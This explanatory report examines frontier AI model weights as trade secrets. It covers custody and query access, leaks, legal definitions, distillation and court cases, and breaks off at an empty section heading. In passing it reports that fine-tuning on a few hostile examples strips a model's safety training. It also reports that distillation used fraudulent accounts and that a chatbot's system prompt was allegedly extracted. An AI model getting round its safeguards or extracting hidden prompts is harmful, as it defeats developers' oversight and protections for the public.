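# Frontier Model Weights as Trade Secrets: Security Practice, Confidential Sharing and Duties to Report

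## What model weights are and why holding them differs from using the model

Model weights are the numerical parameters, set during training, that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output. A large language model such as Claude or GPT consists of a fairly short program that specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and a very large file of weights that supplies the numbers. Nearly all of a model's capability comes from that file. Most companies that develop frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable models of the day, keep the weights secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the use of their best models but share the weights with almost nobody. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its models' weights.

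Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random numbers. The training program takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The size of the error is a single number, the loss L. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope ∂L/∂w, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the program moves the weight a small step down the slope:

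w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training apply similar steps to other material, such as example conversations and scored tasks, and turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. The refusals are therefore stored in the same file of numbers as the abilities, and anyone who can edit that file can change them.

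Closed developers rarely disclose the size of their weight files, but Moonshot AI's releases give a fair idea. The model card for its July 2026 model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, because Moonshot compresses the weights. At the more usual sixteen bits, the same model would take up 5.6 terabytes. The compressed file fits on a two-terabyte portable drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in about three and a half hours. The American research organization RAND (2024) argued that the size of frontier models helps defenders, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than that of a short document, but this is true only if someone is monitoring the network.

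The file is expensive to make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, its 2025 flagship. Epoch used two methods, which gave the same median. One adds the chips' depreciation during the run to the cost of about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Poleg charts Epoch's data to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the most expensive known training run cost roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. All these figures are outsiders' estimates with wide margins of error.

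They also leave out most of the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23 and 12 percent. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs were a minority of the spending at each. Spending has since risen by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, which includes serving customers as well as training.

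A thief who takes the weights gets the product of all that spending without most of the knowledge behind it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas the techniques used to make them spread through code, chat messages and engineers' memories, and can leak in a conversation. Of all a developer's secrets, the weights are therefore the most like a physical object that can be locked away, although access to them can also reveal some of the techniques.

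### Custody and query access

Most people who use a frontier model have only query access. They send an input to the developer's servers, or to those of a cloud company acting for it, and receive an output but not the weights. Custody means holding a copy of the weights, which lets the holder run, alter or copy the model.

With query access, every request passes through someone else's machines. The developer can log the request, screen it with a second model, refuse to answer, slow the customer down or close the account. It can also replace the model overnight and choose its customers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organizations early use of its cybersecurity models to find and fix software flaws, while Anthropic keeps the weights to itself.

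None of that machinery comes with the file. According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only two more things to use the model without restriction or monitoring: the computing power to run it and its architecture, the arrangement of layers that the numbers fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a skilled holder may be able to infer it from them. Computing power is hard for an individual to obtain, since a model like Kimi K3 needs data-center hardware, but running a model costs far less than training one. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison counted seven providers selling access to the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $15 per million tokens of output. A stolen model would cost about as little to run.

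The model's training to refuse is copied along with the file, but a holder can remove it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites two findings on how little this takes. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that further training on as few as ten hostile examples, for less than 20 cents, could undo a model's safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found in 2025 that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards against harmful behavior within minutes.

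Gomes also concludes that keeping weights closed misses the real weakness, because Qi's team ran the 20-cent attack through OpenAI's own interface, on a closed model that customers could pay to fine-tune. This is partly right, since a developer that sells fine-tuning lets customers do some of what they could do if they held the weights. But OpenAI could inspect the training examples, shut the account or withdraw the service, while Moonshot can do none of these to someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.

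No one can recall a copy of a model's weights. Each holder can make more identical copies for the cost of storage, and the original owner cannot know how many exist. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had meant its weights for approved researchers only, but once copies were on file-sharing networks, it could no longer control who had them.

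A developer with only query access to a model can still imitate its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot match or pass it. Amodei has a commercial interest in the matter, but even by his estimate, a secret that cost billions may provide a lead of only a few months.

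### Published and closed weights

A model has open weights when its developer lets others download, run and adapt the weights file. The weights are closed if the developer withholds the file, even if it sells access to the model widely. Gomes makes the same distinction, and also distinguishes open weights from remote access through an interface and from fully open-source software.

A company can sell access to a model without publishing its weights. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and its application programming interface (API), the channel by which other companies' software sends queries. It released the weights only later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November. In between, any paying customer could use the model, but nobody outside Moonshot's circle could hold the weights. The weights of Claude and GPT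 have stayed private for years while hundreds of millions of people have used the models. The legal test for a trade secret depends partly on whether information is generally known, and wide use of a model does not make its weights generally known.

A developer can publish its model weights at any time but cannot make them secret again afterward. RAND left published models out of its study because there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies of them.

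### Two reasons for secrecy

Developers give two reasons for keeping weights closed, one commercial and one protective. A rival with the file could sell the same service without paying for the training. A capable model in the wrong hands could also help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer's monitoring no longer works once someone else holds the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists both reasons among developers' incentives to restrict access to weights. RAND treats commercial motives as having always existed and national security as a motive added when models became more capable.

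Both reasons usually call for the same security measures, so outsiders can't tell from the measures which one a company cares about, and this breeds suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies had warned Washington about powerful open-weight models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that safety rules could entrench the largest firms. Within a week, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of others signed a letter against restrictions on open weights. OpenAI signed too, despite its earlier warnings. Anthropic did not, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Amodei answered that he had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but that he worries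 about capable ones because their makers can neither monitor nor withdraw them.

Kimi K3 shows how the commercial reasons for keeping weights secret differ from the safety reasons. Moonshot published the weights but kept a commercial claim on them. Under the license that Willison quotes, a company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Such a license can work because a hosting business of that size is easy to identify and has assets that a court can reach. It does nothing to prevent misuse, because a criminal group with the file would ignore it. By publishing the weights, Moonshot gave up part of its commercial advantage and all of its control over who uses the model and for what. A developer concerned only with money might reasonably accept that, but one that believed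 its model could help make a weapon could not, whatever license fee it charged.

Gomes criticizes the protective reason, arguing that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes users toward informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody monitors them. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey gives little support to his larger claim, because employees using a forbidden chatbot are very different from an attacker with stolen weights. His evidence on smuggled AI chips is more relevant. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of them.

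### Where a duty to keep quiet comes from

A developer's wish to keep its weights secret does not by itself oblige anyone else to do so. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer has a legitimate login to the servers that hold the weights, and a rival offers her a job. Four kinds of rule may bar her from taking the weights with her, and they differ in whom they bind and who can lift them.

Statutes reach the most people. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and national laws under an EU directive of the same year allow owners of trade secrets to sue people who never promised them anything. The rival is liable along with the engineer if it uses the file and knows, or ought to know, how she got it. This protection applies only if the weights meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Other statutes bind officials. For example, a US federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets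 without legal authority commits a crime.

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so a stranger who finds the file on an unguarded server has not broken one. The usual contract is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which a recipient such as a cloud host or an outside evaluator promises to keep specified information confidential. An NDA can cover material that would fail the statutory test for a trade secret, and it can expire on a date the parties choose.

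Employment overlaps with contract, since technology companies routinely have their staff sign confidentiality terms. But in common-law countries an employee owes the employer a duty of loyalty whether or not she has signed anything. That duty narrows when she leaves. She must still protect the employer's trade secrets, but she may use her general skill and experience elsewhere. The line between the two is hard to draw for know-how but easy for weights, because nobody can memorize 2.8 trillion numbers.

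The owner of a trade secret can publish it or waive an NDA that protects it, but only the government can declassify information, and unauthorized disclosure of classified information can mean prison. Executive Order 13526, of 2009, limits classification to information that is owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the US government. Weights that a company trains with its own money on its own data do not ordinarily qualify, but a version that it fine-tunes on secret material for a defense agency might well.

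A public pledge is a developer's promise to the world about its own conduct, so it imposes none of these duties on the engineer or her new employer. In October 2023, shortly before a safety summit in Britain where governments were collecting such promises, OpenAI wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside OpenAI and its technology partner, Microsoft, and that others got access through the API. Readers of the post gained no contractual right to hold OpenAI to it. The promise also applied to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", so OpenAI can decide, model by model, what it covers.

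## Whether model weights qualify as a trade secret

If an engineer takes a weights file to a rival company, that company is exposed to a trade-secret suit only if the file legally qualifies as a trade secret. Most lawyers who have written on the question think frontier weights do qualify, but no American court appears to have decided it. The closest ruling, from a Beijing court, concerned a cartoon filter and rested on a different branch of law.

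### The American and European definitions

Section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret for civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. The definition covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", including formulas, programs and codes, however the owner stores them. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.

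The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, splits the second condition into two questions for jurors, whether the information is actually secret and whether its value comes from the secrecy. State law differs little from federal law. According to Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, almost all states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and Congress based the federal act on it.

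Dubey (2026) recounts in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that European countries protected trade secrets very unevenly until a 2016 directive gave them their first common definition. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three requirements. The information, "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the circles that normally deal with such information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

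The American and European tests should give the same answer for weights. One possible objection is that nobody could own a single weight, which is a number such as 0.013, and that much of the text that shaped it came from public websites. The European directive's wording about configuration removes this objection, because it allows a secret to consist of the way public parts fit together. The American definition has much the same effect because it lists compilations among the things it covers.

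### Applying the test to a weights file

A weights file is technical information in electronic form. Neither definition requires that the information be readable by a person or have a human author, and the lack of an authorship requirement matters because a training program set the numbers. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), an American law firm, lists weights among the things that can be trade secrets, and says companies turn to trade secret law for machine-generated information partly because it doesn't require a human author.

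In court, an owner also has to specify what the secret is, and many claims fail on this requirement. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) describes a January 2026 decision in which Applied Predictive Technologies, a business analytics company, lost a suit over 14 alleged secrets, including deployment guides and customized data feeds. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, agreed with the trial judge that the company had described them too generally. A developer suing over weights would not have this problem, because it could identify the file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one weight changes. A thief could alter the hash by fine-tuning the model slightly, but an expert could still compare the two sets of weights.

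To be a trade secret, information must be secret from those who could gain from it, chiefly competitors, but its owner may share it with others who agree to keep it confidential. For information that is not generally known, the harder question is usually whether someone could readily ascertain it. Sprankling finds that most courts look at the time, effort and expense a defendant would need to acquire or reproduce it. Weights are among the hardest secrets to ascertain by that measure, and journals do not publish them. A rival could spend several hundred million dollars on its own training run and get a model of similar ability, but its weights would be different, because they depend on the exact data, the order in which the program reads it and the random values training starts from.

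AI may weaken protection for other trade secrets by making the information easier to find out. Sprankling expects courts eventually to consider what an AI system could discover, not only what a person could. A customer list that once took hundreds of hours of telephone calls to compile might then lose its protection. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) reports a broader fear that most trade secrets will become readily ascertainable, but says it is too early to tell. This argument is much weaker for weights. An AI system that could design an excellent training run would still need a data center to carry it out, and the run would produce different weights.

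The bar for economic value is low. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law that Sprankling quotes, requires an advantage over others that is "more than trivial". In the Iowa Supreme Court's more practical wording, information has economic value if a competitor would find it useful and could not duplicate it without cost, time and effort. Frontier weights easily meet this requirement. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting models from theft, argues that a competitor with a stolen copy could wipe out the developer's advantage. Courts have accepted high spending as evidence that others would find the information hard to duplicate, but spending alone does not prove value, since a failed training run can also be expensive.

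The recitals to the European directive, which explain its purposes, describe value slightly more broadly. Under them, information is commercially valuable if its theft would probably harm the holder's technical potential, financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. The theft of frontier weights would probably harm all four.

Whether a developer meets the remaining element, reasonable measures, depends on how it protects its weights, so there is no general answer. Otherwise, there is little doubt that weights qualify. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, writes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the American criteria, as compiled software has for years. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, is more cautious. She answered "Potentially" in Written Description's *Common Questions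 on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), on the evidence that AI companies treat weights as secrets, since releasing them is a large part of what they mean by "open source". That is good evidence of what the companies believe, but a court could still disagree.

### Why developers rely on secrecy

Maisel and Stewart (March 2024) called trade secrets the "de facto" intellectual property right for valuable AI information in *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets*. Attorneys have since told Law360 that companies are turning to trade secret suits partly because AI technologies have little other protection (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

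Copyright would be the obvious alternative, since it protects software and lasts for decades. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably does not cover weights. Their first reason is that the US Copyright Office requires a human author who exercised creative control over the work and actually formed its expressive elements. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but not the values of the weights. The Office has compared a person prompting an image generator to a client instructing an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer training a model is in a similar or weaker position.

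Their second reason is that American copyright excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and weights are almost purely functional. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, against literal copying, and that stealing weights also involves copying them literally. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote an earlier, readable version of the weights. This seems right for the great majority of the weights, although researchers can now edit particular behaviors into a model.

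A developer might instead claim protection for the weights as a database of its training material. Henderson and Lemley are skeptical, because the United States has no separate database right, and scraping whatever is available online involves too little creativity for copyright in the selection. They also consider a variant in which a developer writes some text of its own, trains the model to memorize it, and then claims that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. They doubt any developer would try this in court, because it would have to argue that a model contains copies of its training data, which is what authors suing AI companies allege and the companies deny.

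*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make the trainer the author of the weights. That uncertainty makes authorship a weak basis for protecting an asset worth billions.

A patent gives stronger protection than a trade secret while it lasts, because it binds even a competitor who makes the same invention independently. But it lasts only twenty years, and the applicant must disclose the invention to get it. Hrdy notes on Written Description that this disclosure can happen as soon as 18 months into the process. American patent examiners may also reject AI techniques as abstract ideas, and the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an inventor must be a human being. Hrdy credits another lawyer, Ken Corsello, with the point that if a technique is hard enough to discover that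 it qualifies as a trade secret, its owner will also have trouble discovering that a rival is infringing a patent on it. These points apply to methods rather than to the weights themselves, because a patent protects inventions and a particular list of trillions of numbers is not really an invention.

Contracts do not bind people who never agreed to them, and they may not be enforceable even against those who did. According to Henderson and Lemley, some American courts will not enforce a contract term against copying something that copyright law leaves free to copy, so a weak copyright claim can weaken the contract claim too. As of late 2024, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction under its terms of use, even against obvious misuse, and the most common penalty was closing the user's account.

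Trade-secret law suits the business better than any of these. It requires no registration, author or disclosure, and it can be enforced against people who have no contract with the owner. But it doesn't stop a competitor from developing the same information independently, and protection ends permanently once the information becomes generally known.

### Architecture, data and methods

A court would assess the parts of a model separately, although people in the industry often speak of "the model" as one secret. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, Hrdy (2025) lists algorithms, code, training data and parts of the system's architecture among the things a generative AI company might protect as trade secrets. The claim to protection has a different weakness for each, and losing protection for one does not necessarily mean losing it for the others.

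Architecture is relatively easy to describe and rediscover, and a developer that explains its design in a technical report has given up the secrecy of that design. Visible hardware raises the same problem. In a September 2026 case about autonomous trucks, CreateAI claimed the arrangement of sensors on its vehicles as a secret, although it had shown their types and positions to investors. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) quotes the Texas court's view that such an array could be "no more secret than side-view mirrors of a traditional vehicle".

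Training data usually includes a great deal of public material, so any secret lies in how the developer selected, cleaned and labeled it, or in documents the developer bought or made. Legislators have taken more interest in data than in weights. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation about their training data. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that xAI asked a court to halt enforcement and was denied a preliminary injunction. A summary of the data does not reveal the weights, so a developer can comply with the law and still keep them secret.

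Training methods may be the most valuable secrets after the weights, and they are the hardest to defend. An engineer can memorize a learning-rate schedule. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, memorized facts may be trade secrets if they meet the definition, but they are distinguished from an employee's personal skills. The company must also define the method precisely, and Applied Predictive Technologies' claim failed because it did not. A claim to "our approach to reinforcement learning" would fail too, while a written recipe with its settings might succeed.

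### Published, imitated and outdated models

Publishing weights ends their secrecy, even under a license. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement, but it does not require people who download the weights to keep them confidential. A licensor normally relies on copyright to enforce such a license, so if Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright does not protect weights, Moonshot would have only a contract claim against those who accepted the terms.

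Publishing a model's weights affects the trade secret status of only the version published. OpenAI has released the weights of an open model, as Hrdy notes, but not those behind ChatGPT. A company that fine-tunes Kimi K3 in private could likewise claim the altered weights as a trade secret, although the secret's value would lie only in what the fine-tuning added.

Whether a leak ends protection is less clear. In a DVD encryption case that Sprankling discusses, a California appeals court accepted that information posted online might remain secret if the posting was too obscure or brief for competitors to learn the information. A developer that got its weights removed from an obscure server within an hour might therefore keep its protection. Meta could not have relied on this after its Llama weights leaked to file-sharing networks in 2023. It used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which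 protects copyright owners, to demand that websites remove the copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the demands. They also think Meta probably never had a copyright in the weights.

Serving a model only through an interface leaves the weights secret. Software companies have long claimed their source code as a trade secret even after selling millions of copies of their programs, because buyers receive a compiled version that is hard to turn back into source code. A developer that sells query access is in a stronger position, since its customers do not receive the weights in any form. A developer that puts a small model inside a phone app is closer to a traditional software company, and depends on encryption or contract terms to keep users from extracting the file.

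An interface can still leak other secrets. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, sued Pathway Medical, alleging that it tricked the chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. If a few well-chosen questions can extract a prompt, it may be readily ascertainable. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) suggests that the owner could then argue that the questions were an improper means, especially if they breached the terms of use. Weights are far less exposed, because distillation reproduces a model's behavior without revealing the weights themselves. Hrdy recalls that lawyers on a 2023 panel laughed when she asked whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT. She now regards partial reverse engineering as clearly possible, which affects the weights' value more than their secrecy.

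If a rival independently builds an equally good model, the first developer's weights keep their economic value, because they are still secret and a third company would save a lot of money by stealing them. The owner's lead may be worth less, though. The trade secret claim is weaker if the rival's model is free to download, because then nobody needs to steal weights to get the same ability. The weights would probably still have some value, since someone who had them could search them for security flaws, offer a counterfeit of the original service or learn about the owner's techniques. American courts require little economic value, so the developer could probably still meet the requirement, but the damages might be low.

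Age has a similar effect. CreateAI also claimed trade secret protection for the methods it had used to label road images for convolutional neural networks, an older type of image-recognition system that needed a lot of human annotation. The defendant, Bot Auto, which CreateAI's former chief executive had founded, used a transformer, a newer architecture that needed far less. According to Brown, the court accepted evidence that the old labeling conventions were of little use to the new system. He warns against reading a general rule into this. The court was reviewing the denial of a temporary injunction on an early record, and it had other grounds for its decision, including problems with secrecy.

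Unlike old labeling methods, old weights are a working product by themselves. A thief can use them without fitting them into a newer system, and they lose value only as better models become cheap. Potential value also counts under the statute, and a retired model's weights may reveal a good deal about its successors. Eventually, however, a model could have almost no commercial value and still be able to help someone make a weapon. Trade-secret law would then protect it weakly or not at all, because both definitions depend on the value of secrecy to the business, not on danger to the public.

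### Weights that contain other people's text

Models memorize some of their training data. In a study that Tishler describes, researchers from Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School trained commercial models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books left out of that training. In the most extreme cases, a model reproduced 85 to 90 percent of a book, and some unbroken copied passages exceeded 460 words. Training OpenAI's GPT-4o only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make it reproduce text from books by dozens of unrelated authors, while training on synthetic text was not. The natural explanation is that the weights already contained the books.

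Courts disagree about what this means for copyright. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. It held that song lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models' parameters, and that this was a reproduction in law however the memorization worked (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). The case is now before a higher court in Munich (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*). Also in November 2025, a High Court judge in London took the opposite view of Stability AI's image model, finding that it was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs (The Decoder, *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

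The US Copyright Office's view, quoted in Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a model may itself infringe copyright, depending on whether it has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression from a particular work. In 2023 a federal judge in California called the theory that a model is itself an infringing derivative work "nonsensical", but in 2024 another let a similar claim proceed because protected material might remain inside the model.

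None of this makes the weights public. A user who extracts a chapter of a novel learns the chapter but none of the weights, so the file as a whole stays secret. A thief would do better to challenge the developer's ownership. The American statute defines an owner as someone with "rightful legal or equitable title" to the secret or a license in it, and the European directive protects a person "lawfully controlling" it. If a court has held that the weights contain unlawful copies, a defendant could argue that the developer does not lawfully control them. The argument is apparently untested, and it would be awkward coming from someone who stole the file. A judge might well answer that an author's right in a few books gives a thief no claim to the other trillions of numbers.

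Training on confidential documents raises a different problem, because the text a model memorizes may be someone else's trade secret. Hrdy argues that OpenAI would not gain ownership of a customer's secret by training on it, since it would have no rightful title to it. She adds that the customer might struggle to prove what had happened, and that OpenAI does not promise confidentiality in ChatGPT's ordinary consumer terms. The developer could therefore have a valid trade secret in the weights file as a whole even if some of the text memorized in it belonged to others.

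### What courts have decided

The most prominent American dispute over a frontier developer's secrets did not establish which parts of a model are trade secrets, because the case was dismissed over the defendant's conduct. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its engineers and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again on June 15, the second time without allowing xAI to amend it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

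If the suit had continued, xAI would have had to show that stolen information had shaped OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes this as perhaps the harder problem. Stolen weights would be easier to trace than a stolen method, provided the owner could obtain the defendant's weights for comparison.

A Chinese court has made such a comparison. In June 2020 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that redraws a user's face in manga style in real time. Seven weeks later Yiruike offered a very similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin had trained its model on artists' drawings paired with real images, and it claimed that Yiruike had copied the model's structure and parameters. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment in Douyin's favor on March 31, 2025. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property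 Court* (2025) reports that the judges found the two models highly identical in architecture and convolutional-layer data, and that Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

Reports that the court protected model parameters are therefore correct, but it did so under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on business ethics, and not under trade secret law. The judges considered what Douyin had invested in the model, what it had gained from it, and whether taking it violated the accepted ethics of the field. They did not need to find that the parameters were secret or that Douyin had guarded them. The National Law Review adds that the court refused copyright protection, the outcome Henderson and Lemley predict for American courts.

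The judgment has some weight within China because the Supreme People's Court included it in a September 2025 list of typical cases, which it publishes so that lower courts apply the law consistently (*China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, from China IP Law Update). In one of the list's separate trade-secret cases, the court protected a protein purification process because the complete combination of steps was not public, even though some of the steps were. A developer could use that reasoning to claim its weights as a trade secret in China, but it would have to prove secrecy, which Douyin did not.

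## What trade-secret law forbids and what it allows

Trade-secret law forbids only certain ways of getting a secret, using it or passing it on, known as misappropriation. Owning a trade secret therefore does not give a developer exclusive use of the information.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act defines misappropriation as either acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it, or disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent. The rule on disclosure and use applies to people who used improper means themselves, people who owed a duty to keep the secret or limit its use, and people who knew or should have known that the secret came from someone in either group. It also covers some accidental disclosures. If a developer uploaded its weights to a public site by mistake, a rival that recognized the mistake could not lawfully use them.

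Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. The statute expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works). The European directive is nearly the same, but it protects reverse engineering only by someone with no valid legal duty to refrain from it.

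For most of the ways that weights, or their value, can leave a developer, these rules give a clear answer:

| What happens | Lawful? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies the weights for a rival | No | She breaches her duty of confidence |
| An outsider breaks into the servers | No | Theft and electronic espionage are improper means |
| A recipient under an NDA passes the weights on | No | It breaches a duty of secrecy |
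| A company runs weights that it knows, or should know, someone stole or leaked | No | Use with knowledge is misappropriation |
| A company trains its own model on another model's outputs (distillation) | Unsettled | Courts have not decided whether the outputs carry a secret |
| A customer studies a product it obtained lawfully | Usually | Reverse engineering is a proper means, though a contract may forbid it |
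| A rival trains an equally good model by its own work | Yes | The law allows independent development |

A recipient's liability depends largely on what it knows. A startup that buys a copy of a model in good faith has done nothing wrong, even if the seller stole it. If the owner then sends it proof of the theft and the startup keeps running the model, it becomes liable for that later use.

### Whether distillation takes a trade secret

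Some legal scholars think distillation violates the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but courts have not explicitly decided the question, according to a June 2026 New York Times article excerpted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. American companies distill competitors' models too. Beck Reed Riden reports that Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's. Distillation itself is accepted practice, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

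The argument for calling distillation theft is that the distiller uses query access to rebuild what the developer chose not to release. On this theory, the secret is "the aggregate of learned representations" in the model, so no single answer has to be secret.

A rough precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2020. The defendants had used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a quote, but the court held that taking so many by machine might still be misappropriation of the database behind them. The site had given the public permission to take only as many quotes as a person could look up, far fewer than a bot could collect. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation.

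The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a model's weights cannot be reproduced from its answers, however many are collected, whereas a database of quotes can be reproduced from enough quotes. The developer must therefore define the secret as something other than the file, and may lose, as Applied Predictive Technologies did, because the definition is too vague. Second, an API exists to let other companies' software send queries in bulk, so the developer can hardly claim that it permitted only as many questions as a human could type.

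Distillers can also reply that the developer sold them the outputs. OpenAI's terms, for example, give customers ownership of what the model produces for them, and customers publish such text every day. Distillers can further argue that buying a product, studying it and building a competitor is ordinary reverse engineering. Tishler answers that traditional reverse engineering takes apart a finished product, while distillation targets reasoning and representations that the owner has held back. This difference is real, but the American statute does not limit reverse engineering to products that the buyer can hold.

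Developers can also rely on their terms of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this has probably broken a contract. Tishler considers it an open question whether the customer has also used improper means. The statute refers to breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, and a promise not to train a rival model differs from a duty of secrecy. In 2012 a federal court in California, applying state law, held in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* that a license forbidding reverse engineering did not make reverse engineering an improper means. A developer could instead cite the part of the definition about duties to limit the use of a secret, but that helps only if the customer received a secret. European developers may have a better argument, because the directive's recitals accept reverse engineering "except when otherwise contractually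 agreed".

A paying customer who uses its own name but distills the model against the terms of service has therefore probably only breached its contract. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names is more exposed to a trade-secret claim, because misrepresentation is an improper means. The developer would still have to show that what the company obtained through those accounts was a trade secret.

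The plaintiff would also have to prove what the defendant did with the outputs. Musk testified that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice. Validation, like distillation, involves large numbers of structured queries, so the plaintiff would need to trace the outputs into a training run. The problem gets harder if the distilled model's developer publishes its weights and a startup builds a product on them. Tishler doubts that anyone can say when such a startup has "reason to know" of a breach several steps earlier.

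### OpenEvidence v. Pathway

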